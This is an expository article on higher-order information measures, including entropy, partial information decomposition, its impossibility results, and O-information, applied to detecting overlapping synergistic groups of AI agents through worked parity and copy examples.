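# Higher-order information measures and overlapping synergistic groups of AI agents

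## What it means for a group to hold information jointly

Higher-order information measures are quantities from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, that describe how three or more variables depend on one another. Most everyday statistics, such as correlation, compare variables two at a time, whereas higher-order measures deal with dependence that can be seen only when every member of a group is included. Researchers have applied them to recordings of neurons, to Baroque musical scores, and more recently to collections of AI agents, which are programs that run on language models and act over many steps. They hope that an observer could work out from the agents' behaviour alone which of them function together as one actor. An agent may belong to several such groups at once.

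### Three agents and three bits

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each output one bit (0 or 1) per round. A and B each choose theirs by tossing a fair coin, and C outputs 1 exactly when A and B differ. Computer scientists call this rule exclusive-or (XOR), or parity, because the number of 1s is always even. The only possible rounds are 000, 011, 101 and 110, and they are equally likely.

Someone who watches only A and C sees 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often and would reasonably conclude that the two agents are independent. The same is true of the other two pairs. But any two of the bits determine the third.

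If A instead tosses a coin and B and C repeat the result, the only possible rounds are 000 and 111. Every pair agrees, and any one agent's bit determines the other two.

We can measure this difference with entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable X whose outcomes have probabilities p(x), the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The same formula applies to several variables together. In the parity group, each agent has 1 bit of entropy and each pair has 2. The trio also has 2, because any two agents' values determine the third, which leaves only four equally likely rounds. In the copy group, each agent, each pair and the whole trio have 1 bit.

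Mutual information is the amount by which observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). For A and C, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits in the parity group and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit in the copy group. X can also stand for several agents together. A and B together provide 1 bit of information about C in both groups, so this total does not distinguish the two groups.

Conditional mutual information distinguishes the parity group from the copy group. I(X;Y|Z) is the information X gives about Y once Z is known, and it equals H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(Z) − H(X,Y,Z). With A and C as the pair and B as the known variable, the parity group gives 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 1 bit and the copy group gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Learning B's bit makes A and C dependent in the parity group and removes their dependence in the copy group.

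| Quantity, in bits | Parity group | Copy group |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one agent | 1 | 1 |
| Joint entropy of a pair | 2 | 1 |
| Joint entropy of all three | 2 | 1 |
| Mutual information of A and C | 0 | 1 |
| Mutual information of A and C, given B | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information of A and B together with C | 1 | 1 |

In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) used much the same two cases to introduce the terms the field now uses. Redundancy is the same information available from each of several variables alone. In the copy group, either A or B is enough to give C's bit. Synergy is information that a set of variables holds together and that no smaller part of the set holds, like the bit about C in the parity group. Unique information is held by only one of the sources. If C copied A while B tossed its own coin, all the information about C would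 be unique to A.

If one agent drops out of the copy group, the remaining two still carry the shared bit, but if any agent drops out of the parity group, an observer is left with two independent random bits.

Most groups mix redundancy and synergy, which makes the verbal definitions harder to apply. Suppose C outputs 1 only when A and B both do, as when a payment needs two approvals. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011) worked through this case in *Multivariate information measures*, with fair coins as inputs. A and B each give 0.311 bits about C on their own, and together they give 0.811. The joint figure exceeds the sum of the separate ones by 0.189 bits, which could reasonably be called the synergy. But if A and B give the same 0.311 bits, the sum counts them twice, and the synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits. Williams and Beer's method gives 0.5. Timme and colleagues observed that researchers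 had never fixed precise meanings for "synergy" and "redundancy", so no measure could be considered the correct one.

### What pairs and partitions leave out

A common way to look for groups is to score every pair, link the pairs that score high, and search the resulting network for densely connected regions. This procedure finds no links in the parity group. *The functional structure of cortical neuronal networks grown in vitro*, a study of cultured nerve cells, describes the same problem for three cells in an XOR arrangement, where a pairwise analysis infers no connections and so misses the three-cell group.

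More data would not reveal the dependence in any pair, because the mutual information of each pair is zero. This remains true when the rule is noisy. If C follows the parity rule in a random 90 per cent of rounds and breaks it in the rest, A and B together still give about 0.53 bits about C, but the mutual information of each pair is still exactly zero. Checking trios would find this dependence but can miss dependence among larger groups. For example, if ten agents' bits are random except that their parity is always even, every group of nine looks independent.

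The parity rule is a limiting case, though, and real groups may be easier to detect. Suppose A and B toss biased coins that come up 1 a quarter of the time. C's bit then has an entropy of 0.954 bits, all of which A and B jointly supply, and A alone now gives 0.143 bits about it. Given enough rounds, a pairwise method would detect the group but underrate it, finding two weak links, A to C and B to C, instead of one strict constraint on all three agents.

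Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Dark Matter* that synergy comes to dominate systems as the number of their components grows, and that commonly used modelling tools severely underestimate it. If this holds for populations of AI agents, pairwise maps of them would leave out most of their structure. Synergy would also be so common that finding it in a group would hardly show that the group is special.

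Ordinary clustering methods raise a separate difficulty because they return a partition, a division in which every member belongs to exactly one group. Suppose two agents join the parity trio. D tosses a coin, and E outputs 1 exactly when C and D differ. C then belongs to two parity groups, one with A and B and the other with D and E. No partition can represent both. If the method groups C with A and B, then D and E look like two unrelated coin tosses. If it groups C with D and E, the same happens to A and B. Putting all five in one block keeps every dependency but doesn't show that there are two groups.

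A hypergraph, a network whose links can join three or more nodes, can represent the five-agent example because two such links may share a node. But allowing overlap also lets in groups that nobody designed. In the example, E's bit always equals the parity of A, B and D, so these four agents satisfy a parity rule of their own, and any three of them look independent. None of the four computes its output from the other three. The group is a by-product of the two rules, but a search for every synergistic group would list it alongside the two that the rules directly create.

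### From a synergistic group to a unit

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked when a system of language-model agents is a collection of individuals and when it is an integrated collective, and looked for the answer in synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, then proposed that a system's behaviour is emergent, in the sense of being more than the sum of its parts, only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to its task. This makes such synergy a necessary condition, so its absence can rule a system out, but its presence does not show that the system acts as one.

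In the parity trio, all the information that A and B give about C is synergistic, yet A and B toss their coins without any regard for C. Few people would call the three a unit, in the sense of a collective whose members function together as one actor. What tests would establish that is a separate question. Finding a synergistic group among AI agents therefore doesn't by itself show that the group is a unit, and the question is how often such groups are.

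A measure can identify every group that is a unit and still be wrong about most of the groups it identifies. Ten agents make 120 possible trios. Suppose two of these trios are units, and the measure identifies both, along with 5 per cent of the other 118. About six of its eight findings are then wrong.

An analyst can mistake a statistical accident for a group, attribute a real group to joint action when it arises from something else, or miss a group that does act as a unit.

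In a short record, agents can appear to follow a joint rule by chance. Three agents that toss independent coins for four rounds have a one-in-eight chance of obeying the parity rule, or its exact opposite, in every round. Ten such agents form 120 trios, of which 15 would be expected to do so by chance. After twenty rounds, the expected number falls to about 0.0002. Riedl warns that estimates from small samples tend to be too high and can produce false positives, and that the error grows with more categories, larger groups and shorter records.

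A longer record cannot show whether real synergy comes from the agents' own computation or from another source. Suppose a scheduling program gives the three agents their bits, always with even parity, and the agents only pass them on. The outcomes have the same probabilities as when C computes its bit from A and B. The same is true when A computes its bit from B and C, because the parity rule treats all three agents alike. The measures depend only on these probabilities, so an analyst cannot distinguish the cases with the measures alone.

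*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) distinguishes mechanism, the rules by which parts influence each other, from behaviour, the statistical pattern that results. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, variables that never interact can become dependent as a group because they all respond to an environment that the analyst does not observe. AI agents often share such an environment, such as a prompt, a feedback signal or the same underlying model. In Riedl's experiment, the agents exchanged no messages, but feedback on the group's total linked them from round to round. To tell a common driver from direct interaction, Pérez-Reche recommends intervening to cut the suspected driver, observing the candidate hidden variables, or using a time resolution fine enough to separate simultaneous from sequential influence.

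The plainest example of a unit that goes unnoticed is a set of clones. Ten copies of one model that follow one plan and give the same answer in every round would strike most observers as a single actor, but informationally they are a larger version of the copy group. Riedl and Rosas state that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information. Redundancy can also hide synergy. One score in Riedl's experiment takes how well the group's total predicts its own future and subtracts what each agent predicts separately. Information that several agents share is subtracted several times, so the score can be negative even in a group that has synergy. Pérez-Reche describes work by Robiglio and colleagues in which genuine group interactions left a trace of synergy only within a limited range of conditions, and collective ordering could mask it. A population of agents may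 therefore contain units even when a search finds no synergy.

### History of the measures

McGill (1954), in *Multivariate information transmission*, made the first attempt to measure dependence among three variables. His interaction information is how much knowing a third variable changes the information between the other two, which is +1 bit for the parity group and −1 bit for the copy group. Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960, and Han introduced its counterpart, dual total correlation, in 1978. Both describe the dependence in a whole set of variables with a single number. McGill's measure, meanwhile, came to be seen as odd because nobody could explain what it meant for a variable to provide negative information. In 2010 Williams and Beer traced the negative values to the mixing of synergy with redundancy, and proposed partial information decomposition, which splits the two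 into separate information atoms. The number of atoms grows so fast with the number of variables that the full decomposition is practical only for small groups. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed a summary that requires less computation, the O-information. It is total correlation minus dual total correlation, and is negative when synergy dominates. Earlier work had called this difference "enigmatic information". In 2025 Riedl applied partial information decomposition to groups of language-model agents that had to guess numbers adding up to a hidden target.

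## Partial information decomposition and the proofs of its limits

Partial information decomposition (PID) divides the information that several variables, called sources, carry about another variable, the target, according to which sources supply it. The analyst chooses the target, which might be one agent's output, the group's score on a task or a log of everything the group does. Each part's label lists sets of sources, and these sets may overlap, so PID looks well suited to finding groups of agents that share members. But mathematicians have proved that no definition of the parts can have all the properties one would expect, and their counterexamples are mostly built from the parity rule.

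### Two sources and four atoms

Let agents A and B be the sources and T the target. PID then has four information atoms: the redundancy R, the information unique to each agent, U_A and U_B, and the synergy S. They must add up to quantities that an analyst can compute from data:

- I(A;T) = R + U_A
- I(B;T) = R + U_B
- I(A,B;T) = R + U_A + U_B + S

The three equations cannot determine all four unknowns. Subtracting the two single-agent equations from the joint one gives S − R = I(A,B;T) − I(A;T) − I(B;T), so the data determine only the difference between synergy and redundancy. In the earlier payment example, where each agent alone provides 0.311 bits, this difference is 0.189 bits.

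A redundancy function is a rule that sets the missing value, R, from which the equations give the other three atoms. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no atom may be negative, R cannot exceed the information either agent supplies alone or be less than I(A;T) + I(B;T) − I(A,B;T). The payment example must therefore have between 0.189 and 0.5 bits of synergy. In the parity group, A and B each supply nothing alone, so R is 0 and the synergy is 1 bit under any rule that keeps the atoms non-negative.

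### Choosing a redundancy function

Williams and Beer's function, I_min, starts from specific information, the amount a source supplies about one value t of the target T. For agent A this is I(A;t) = Σ p(a|t) log₂ [p(t|a) / p(t)], summed over A's possible outputs a. The function takes the smaller of I(A;t) and I(B;t) for each t, then averages over t. A simpler rule, minimum mutual information, takes the smaller of I(A;T) and I(B;T). Riedl and Rosas describe it as the standard choice for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables and as an upper bound on redundancy for other variables.

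Suppose A and B toss separate coins and T is a log that records both results. Each agent supplies 1 bit about the log and together they supply 2, so S − R = 0. Synergy and redundancy are therefore equal, and the redundancy function determines how large they are. The log has four equally likely values, and knowing either coin's result halves the possibilities. Each agent thus supplies 1 bit of specific information about whichever value occurs, and I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy. That leaves no unique information, and the other bit counts as synergy. Minimum mutual information gives the same answer.

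Harder and colleagues objected in 2013 that A reveals only one half of the log and B only the other. They argued that I_min counts equal amounts of information as the same information. They proposed the identity property, which requires the redundancy to equal the mutual information between the sources when the target is the two sources listed together. A weaker version, independent identity, requires only that this redundancy be zero when the sources are independent.

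The BROJA measure, named after the initials of its five authors, satisfies both. It rests on the idea that A's unique information should depend only on how A relates to T and how B relates to T. U_A is the smallest value of I(A;T|B) among all joint distributions that preserve these two relationships. In the log example, T contains both coins, so the two relationships fix the whole distribution. U_A and U_B are 1 bit each, and there is no redundancy or synergy.

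A pointwise measure calculates redundancy for each outcome before averaging. One such measure, shared exclusions, is based on what two observers would both know. If both coins land 0, the observer of A knows that A = 0 and the observer of B knows that B = 0, so both know that at least one coin is 0. This rules out the log entry 11 and raises the probability of the true entry from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The other outcomes give the same value, so the average redundancy is 0.415 bits. Each agent has 0.585 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.415 bits.

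| Synergy in bits | Parity rule | Payment with two approvals | Log of two separate coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Minimum mutual information | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| BROJA | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.311 | 0.415 |

Shared exclusions gives the parity rule less than half a bit of synergy because its redundancy there is negative. Suppose A and B are both 0, so T = 0. Both observers know that at least one of the two coins is 0, which leaves three combinations, only one of which makes T equal 0. Their shared knowledge therefore lowers the probability of the true value from 1/2 to 1/3. Matthias and colleagues defend such negative values as misinformation, and this interpretation is coherent. But the measure is awkward for someone looking for groups, because it assigns exactly the same synergy to two agents bound by the parity rule as to two agents with nothing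 in common.

Agreeing on a list of desirable properties would not settle the matter either. In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) give an explicit formula for two sources that satisfies every axiom they list, including independent identity. They replace A with a variable A′ that relates to T just as A does but is independent of B once T is known, and take I(A′;T|B) as A's unique information. The formula agrees with BROJA for the log, but for the payment example it gives 0.270 bits of synergy where BROJA gives 0.5.

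Riedl and Rosas describe one test for synergy whose target has the same form as the log, since it is the next outputs of a pair of agents taken together. Suppose each agent tends to repeat its own last output, equally strongly and regardless of what the other does. Minimum mutual information then classes as synergy half of the information that the pair's last outputs give about its next outputs.

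### Three or more sources

With more sources, an atom is a piece of information that some coalitions of sources can supply and others cannot. If a coalition can supply it, so can any coalition that contains it, so a label needs to list only the smallest coalitions that can. No coalition on such a list contains another, which makes the list an antichain. For two sources, {1}{2} is the redundancy, {1} and {2} are the unique atoms, and {1,2} is the synergy. Three sources have 18 labels. One of them, {1}{2,3}, marks information that agent 1 can supply alone and that agents 2 and 3 can also supply, but only together.

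The coalitions in a label can also overlap. Suppose T is a secret bit, agent 2 holds a random key, and agents 1 and 3 hold the same encrypted copy, which is the parity of the secret and the key. Agent 2 can decrypt the secret with either agent 1 or agent 3, but agents 1 and 3 cannot decrypt it together, and no agent can decrypt it alone. All the information about T then belongs to the atom {1,2}{2,3}, whose coalitions share agent 2. Four of the 18 labels contain overlapping coalitions.

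The five-agent example from the previous section, in which C obeys one parity rule with A and B and another with D and E, shows that the groups a decomposition identifies depend on the target. If the target is E, the information about it belongs to the atom {C,D}{A,B,D}. Adding E to each coalition gives the group C, D and E, which a rule creates directly, and the group A, B, D and E, which is a by-product of the two rules. The group A, B and C is missing. If the target is C, the atom is {A,B}{D,E}, which gives both groups that the rules create directly but omits the by-product. No single target identifies all three groups, so an analyst would have to repeat the decomposition with different agents as the target.

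To calculate the atoms, the analyst arranges the labels in a lattice. One label lies below another if every coalition in the higher label contains a coalition from the lower one. For example, {1}{2} lies below {1}, which lies below {1,2}. The redundancy function gives each label a total, which is the information that every coalition in the label can supply. Starting at the bottom, the analyst subtracts the atoms already found below each label from that label's total, and the remainder is the label's atom.

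For n sources, the number of atoms is two less than the nth Dedekind number, which counts antichains, but the data give only 2ⁿ − 1 equations.

| Sources | Atoms | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

If one agent in a group of ten is the target, the other nine are sources, and the number of atoms has 42 digits. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. Even if a computer could finish the calculation for six sources, the result would say little about the agents. With one bit for each agent and the target, it would derive 7.8 million atoms from the probabilities of only 128 joint outcomes, so most of the detail would come from the redundancy function.

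Riedl and Rosas list four ways around the problem. An analyst can calculate only selected atoms, use a reduced decomposition whose size grows in proportion to the number of sources, decompose small subsets such as all trios and combine the results, or use a single number such as the O-information. Each option loses some of what made PID attractive for finding groups. For example, decomposing trios misses larger groups, and a single number doesn't identify which sources are involved.

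### Three bits that do not fit into two

The calculation's size is a problem for large groups, but the atoms themselves have problems with as few as three sources. Let the sources be the three agents of the parity group and T be a log of all three bits. The total information is the agents' joint entropy, 2 bits.

Each of the three agents supplies 1 bit about the log. Any two agents' bits are independent and determine the third, so a log of those two alone would be equivalent to the full log. Independent identity therefore requires zero redundancy between every pair. If no atom can be negative, every atom that two agents could each supply alone must be zero. The three agents' bits must then be in separate atoms, which add up to at least 3 bits, although the total is only 2.

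The relevant atoms are {1}{2,3}, {2}{1,3} and {3}{1,2}, because each agent has its own bit and the other two can work it out together. The sum counts the single parity rule three times, once under each atom.

Rauh and colleagues (2014) used this example to prove that no redundancy function can satisfy five axioms together for three sources. Three of the axioms come from Williams and Beer: symmetry (the order of the sources does not matter), self-redundancy (a single source's redundancy is its mutual information with the target) and monotonicity (adding a source cannot increase redundancy). The other two are the identity property and the requirement that no atom be negative. Matthias and colleagues have since shown that a weaker set is enough for the contradiction: non-negative atoms, independent identity and re-encoding invariance (relabelling a variable's values changes nothing). The original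 proof had relied on re-encoding invariance without stating it. The conflict arises for any number of sources from three upwards, but not for two, where BROJA satisfies all three conditions.

Sevostianov and Feinerman (2024), in *Synergy as the failure of distributivity*, trace the problem to a rule that holds for sets but not for information. If A, B and C are sets, the part of C that lies in A and B combined is the part in A plus the part in B, with any overlap counted once. In the parity group, A and B together determine C's bit, but neither alone gives any information about it. PID takes from set theory the picture of information as regions in a Venn diagram, which cannot represent synergy. For three variables, Sevostianov and Feinerman show that the amount of synergy equals the amount by which the set rule fails.

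### Adding up targets and subsystems

A researcher might respond by giving up independent identity, an assumption specific to PID that I_min already violates. But the main theorem of Matthias and colleagues does not depend on it. They consider three properties of ordinary mutual information: it is never negative, it does not change under re-encoding, and it obeys a chain rule. Applied to redundancy, the chain rule says that redundancy about a target with two components equals redundancy about one component plus redundancy about the other once the first is known. This would make it convenient to study agents over time, because an analyst could add up results from successive rounds.

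No decomposition can have all three properties, even with only two sources. Suppose A and B each toss a separate fair coin, X is the parity of the two results, and the target consists of A's bit and X. If the analyst starts with A's bit, the redundancy is zero because B has no information about it. Once A's bit is known, A has nothing to add about X, so the redundancy is again zero. If the analyst starts with X instead, the redundancy is zero because neither agent alone has any information about X. But once X is known, A and B each determine A's bit, which gives 1 bit of redundancy. The total is 0 bits in one order and 1 bit in the other, although the target is the same.

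Matthias and colleagues construct a decomposition that keeps the chain rule and non-negative atoms, but its results depend on the order of the variables. If A's bit comes first, each agent has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy, but if X comes first, there is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Whether an analyst using it finds a synergistic pair could therefore depend on the order of the columns in the data. Defining the atoms through synergy rather than redundancy would not help, because a chain rule for either implies one for every atom.

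Even if atoms can be negative, the contradiction remains when the analyst requires only that a source with no information about the target shares none, and that two sources which each determine the target share all the information about it. Shared exclusions keeps the chain rule but violates the first requirement, which is why it gives −0.585 bits of redundancy under the parity rule. Matthias and colleagues compare existing measures. All the measures listed below are invariant under re-encoding, and the last is a pointwise measure by Ince that counts changes in surprise common to the sources.

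| Measure | No negative atoms | Target chain rule | Independent identity | Defined for three or more sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| BROJA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shared exclusions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Common change in surprisal | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A further requirement, which Lyu and colleagues call subsystem consistency, is that the information agents 1 and 2 supply should stay the same when an analyst adds agent 3, although the existing atoms may split into finer ones. The parity example violates this requirement. Lyu and colleagues prove that no rule for adding atoms, including one that subtracts the bit the sum counts too often, can meet it for three sources if the redundancy function satisfies symmetry, monotonicity, self-redundancy and independent identity.

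The proof compares the parity log with a larger system in which each of three agents holds three bits. The agents' first bits obey a parity rule, as do their second bits and their third bits, and the three sets are independent of each other. The target consists of agent 1's first bit, agent 2's second and agent 3's third. As in the parity log, each agent has one bit of the target that the other two can work out together, so the atoms are the same: 1 bit each for {1}{2,3}, {2}{1,3} and {3}{1,2}. But the target bits are now independent and the total is 3 bits instead of 2, so no formula that takes only the atoms as input can return both totals.

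A follow-up paper, *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026), removes the axioms from the argument. It considers only systems in which a coalition either determines a given bit of the target or has no information about it, and it labels each bit with the smallest coalitions that determine it. The three-rule system qualifies, as does a version with an extra constraint that makes the target's third bit the parity of the other two. The two systems again have identical atoms, but their totals are 3 and 2 bits respectively. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the labels are at fault because they cannot record relations between atoms, and suggest that a hypergraph might do so.

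This result is narrower than its presentation suggests. It covers methods that label each bit of the target by who can recover it, but I_min does not work that way. I_min puts 1 bit in {1}{2}{3} and 2 bits in {1,2}{1,3}{2,3} for the system with 3 bits, and 1 bit in each for the system with 2 bits. The atoms' values therefore differ between the systems, and they add up correctly in both. However, I_min has the problem that Harder and colleagues identified. In the system with 3 bits, it counts one bit as shared by all three agents, although any two of them are independent.

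Researchers disagree about what to give up. Matthias and colleagues argue that the sums must hold. Whatever A reveals about the target, B either reveals too or does not, so redundancy and unique information must add up to A's total, or the names are wrong. Lyu and colleagues consider it a mistake to sum over separate parts. In either case, an analyst with three or more agents cannot in general have both labels that identify which agents can recover each piece of information and amounts that add up to the total.

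### Decomposition without a target

The labels change with the target, so an analyst looking for groups might prefer a method that doesn't need a target. Partial entropy decomposition, which Ince proposed in 2017, applies the same lattice to the joint entropy of a set of variables. For two agents, H(A) = R + U_A, H(B) = R + U_B and H(A,B) = R + U_A + U_B + S, where R is redundant entropy, U_A and U_B are each agent's unique entropy, and S is synergistic entropy. Ordinary mutual information is therefore I(A;B) = R − S.

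Two independent coins have no mutual information, so their redundant entropy R and synergistic entropy S must be equal, but they need not be zero. If the analyst measures redundant entropy by the pointwise reasoning used for the log, it is the surprise of learning that at least one coin has its actual value. That statement has a probability of 3/4, so R and S are each 0.415 bits. Independent agents would then show synergy, and an analyst would have to subtract the amount they produce before interpreting the result.

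Lyu and colleagues propose a different scheme for exactly three variables. It keeps only the ten labels in which a variable appears on its own, and requires {1}{2,3}, {2}{1,3} and {3}{1,2} to have equal values. The joint entropy is the sum of the ten atoms minus one copy of that value. For the parity group, this gives the correct joint entropy of 3 − 1 = 2 bits and one synergy value for the whole trio, without treating any agent as the target.

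The scheme is sensitive to noise, however, because it counts information as redundant only if an observer could compute it with certainty from each of the three variables alone. If three agents each reproduce a hidden coin toss with 90 per cent accuracy and make their errors independently, no information meets that standard, so the redundancy is zero and the synergy is −0.23 bits. AI agents that mostly agree would produce values like this. Lyu and colleagues report that nobody has proposed a corresponding rule for four or more variables.

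### Whether the choice matters in practice

Riedl and Rosas accept that some of the properties researchers want are incompatible, but say that many of the measures agree in practical cases. They consider no measure best for every purpose, and say the choice should depend on the problem and the data. Some measures, for example, work only for discrete variables. Matthias and colleagues point out that the theorems do not rule out a measure that satisfies all the properties on a restricted class of distributions, and that their counterexamples do not settle the case of measures meant only for continuous variables. They also cite artificial neural networks whose neurons learn by adjusting PID quantities. These networks perform well even though researchers dispute what the quantities mean.

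Whether agreement between measures is good evidence depends on which measures agree. Riedl's experiment with language-model agents used minimum mutual information and, as a check, I_min. Both compare amounts of information regardless of content, and both give one bit of synergy for the record of two separate coin flips. Their agreement therefore cannot rule out this kind of false positive, but a check with BROJA could.

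The neural network example does not carry over to finding groups, because a training signal only has to improve performance, whereas a label has to name the right agents. With three or more sources, measures can differ in the labels they assign as well as the amounts. In the parity log, I_min assigns 1 bit to {1}{2}{3}, which any agent could supply alone, and 1 bit to {1,2}{1,3}{2,3}, which any pair could supply. Labelling each bit by who can recover it instead assigns everything to {1}{2,3}, {2}{1,3} and {3}{1,2}.

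Choosing a measure to suit the problem works only if some measure addresses that problem. BROJA can be interpreted in terms of decisions. If A has no unique information about the target, someone whose decision depends on the target does at least as well by consulting B as by consulting A. Shared exclusions describes what several observers all know. Neither interpretation defines when agents belong to one group, so an analyst asking that question has little basis for choosing between the two measures.

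For a pair of sources, the analyst can sometimes avoid the choice. If the two sources jointly provide more information about the target than the sum of what each provides separately, as in the payment example, every measure without negative atoms gives a positive value for synergy. This test misses synergy when redundancy is equal or greater, and a positive result applies only to the chosen target.

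## O-information and other measures that give one number per group

The O-information needs no target, and analysts can calculate it for groups far too large for PID. But it describes a whole group with only one number, negative for synergy and positive for redundancy, and does not split the information into atoms as PID does.

### Constraints and shared randomness

The O-information, written Ω, is the difference between two older measures of dependence in a group of n variables:

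- TC = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)
- DTC = H(X) − Σ H(Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ)
- Ω = TC − DTC

Here X is the whole group and X₋ᵢ is every agent except i. Total correlation (TC) is how much lower the joint entropy is than it would be if the agents were independent. Dual total correlation (DTC) is the joint entropy minus the uncertainty that remains about each agent once all the others are known. This leaves the randomness that at least two agents share.

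Rosas and colleagues interpret TC as the strength of a group's collective constraints and DTC as the amount of its shared randomness. The parity trio has one constraint and 2 bits of shared randomness, so TC is 1 bit, DTC is 2 bits and Ω is −1 bit. The copy trio has two constraints (B repeats A, and C repeats A) but only 1 bit of shared randomness, so TC is 2 bits, DTC is 1 bit and Ω is +1 bit.

If n agents all repeat one coin toss, their joint entropy is 1 bit, so TC is n − 1. The other agents' bits determine each agent's bit, so DTC equals the joint entropy, 1, and Ω is n − 2. If n − 1 agents toss separate coins and the last chooses its bit to make the parity even, the joint entropy is n − 1 bits. TC is then 1, DTC is n − 1 and Ω is 2 − n.

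Rosas and colleagues prove that these values are the limits for any group whose members output one bit each. A value of −1 is the strongest possible synergy in a trio but only a weak tendency toward synergy among ten agents, where the limit is −8. We can also infer little from it about pairs in the larger group, because Rosas and colleagues' bounds on how much two members can depend on each other take effect only when Ω is within 1 bit of its limit.

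### Comparing a group with its subgroups

The O-information can also be written as a comparison between the whole group and the n subgroups that result from leaving out one agent at a time. The uncertainty that remains about agent i is H(Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) = H(X) − H(X₋ᵢ), so DTC = Σ H(X₋ᵢ) − (n − 1)H(X). The total correlations of the subgroups add up to Σ TC(X₋ᵢ) = (n − 1) Σ H(Xᵢ) − Σ H(X₋ᵢ), because each agent belongs to n − 1 of them. Subtracting this sum from (n − 1)TC(X) cancels the single-agent entropies and leaves DTC:

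- DTC = (n − 1)TC(X) − Σ TC(X₋ᵢ)
- Ω = Σ TC(X₋ᵢ) − (n − 2)TC(X)

In *The many faces of multivariate information*, Varley (2026) explains the factor n − 2. Leaving out each agent in turn gives n subgroups, and a dependence between two agents remains in n − 2 of them. If a group consists only of separate dependent pairs, the subgroups' total correlations add up to (n − 2)TC(X), and Ω is zero. A parity rule for the whole group disappears when any agent is left out, so the sum is zero and Ω is −(n − 2). If the agents are copies of one another, leaving one out removes little of the dependence, so the sum exceeds (n − 2)TC(X) and Ω is positive.

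Varley replaces the 2 in the O-information formula with an adjustable number k and defines Δₖ = (n − k)TC(X) − Σ TC(X₋ᵢ). For k = 2 this is −Ω, and for k = 1 it is DTC. If a group contains one parity rule that joins m agents, Δₖ equals m − k, so m is the value of k at which Δₖ is zero. This works even if the group also includes unrelated agents. But every Δₖ is a combination of TC and DTC, so the series adds no information to those two numbers. For a group with separate parity rules for three and for seven agents, Δₖ is zero at k = 5, although no rule joins five agents.

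### What a single number hides

Rosas and colleagues show that the O-information of a group made up of independent subgroups is the sum of the subgroups' O-informations. An agent that is independent of all the others adds zero, so a parity trio combined with seven such agents still has an O-information of −1 bit. A negative value for a group of ten therefore does not mean that all ten take part in the synergy.

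Opposite structures can also cancel when their contributions are added. Suppose each of three agents outputs two bits per round. The first bits are copies of one coin toss, and the second bits obey the parity rule. Each agent has 2 bits of entropy and the trio has 3, so TC is 6 − 3 = 3. Any two agents' outputs determine the third's, so DTC is also 3. Ω is therefore 0, because the copied bits contribute +1 and the parity bits contribute −1. Language-model agents could easily produce such a mixture, because a shared prompt makes parts of their output alike even when they divide the work.

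The S-information, TC + DTC, distinguishes this trio from three unrelated agents. It equals Σ I(Xᵢ;X₋ᵢ), the information the rest of the group gives about each agent, summed over all agents. *Hyperharmonic analysis for the study of high-order information-theoretic signals* (Medina-Mardones, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) describes S-information as the overall strength of dependence and O-information as its dominant character. S-information is zero only if all the agents are independent. In the mixed trio, each agent has two bits and the other two agents determine both, so the S-information is 6 bits.

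However, high S-information with zero O-information does not prove that redundancy and synergy have cancelled. Suppose A and B share one coin flip, B and C share a second, and C and A share a third. Each agent outputs the two flips it holds. No bit is common to all three agents, and no parity rule links their outputs. Yet each agent has 2 bits of entropy, each pair has 3 and the trio has 3, as in the mixed trio. Any formula that uses only these entropies therefore gives the same result for both trios.

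| Group | TC | DTC | O-information | S-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity trio | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Copy trio | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Trio with a copied bit and a parity bit each | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Trio in which each pair shares a coin | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

*Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (2016) introduced this pair of cases to show that no standard Shannon measure can tell them apart. PID can, with a suitable redundancy function. With C as the target, BROJA gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for the mixed trio, but 1 bit of unique information from each of A and B when pairs share coins. I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy in both cases. As *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) points out, the PID atoms add up to only 2 of the trio's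 3 bits, because they cover only the information the sources provide about the target. *Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022) separates the cases without a target, using a different family of measures called model-free interactions. The three-way interaction is zero when pairs share coins and negative for the mixed trio.

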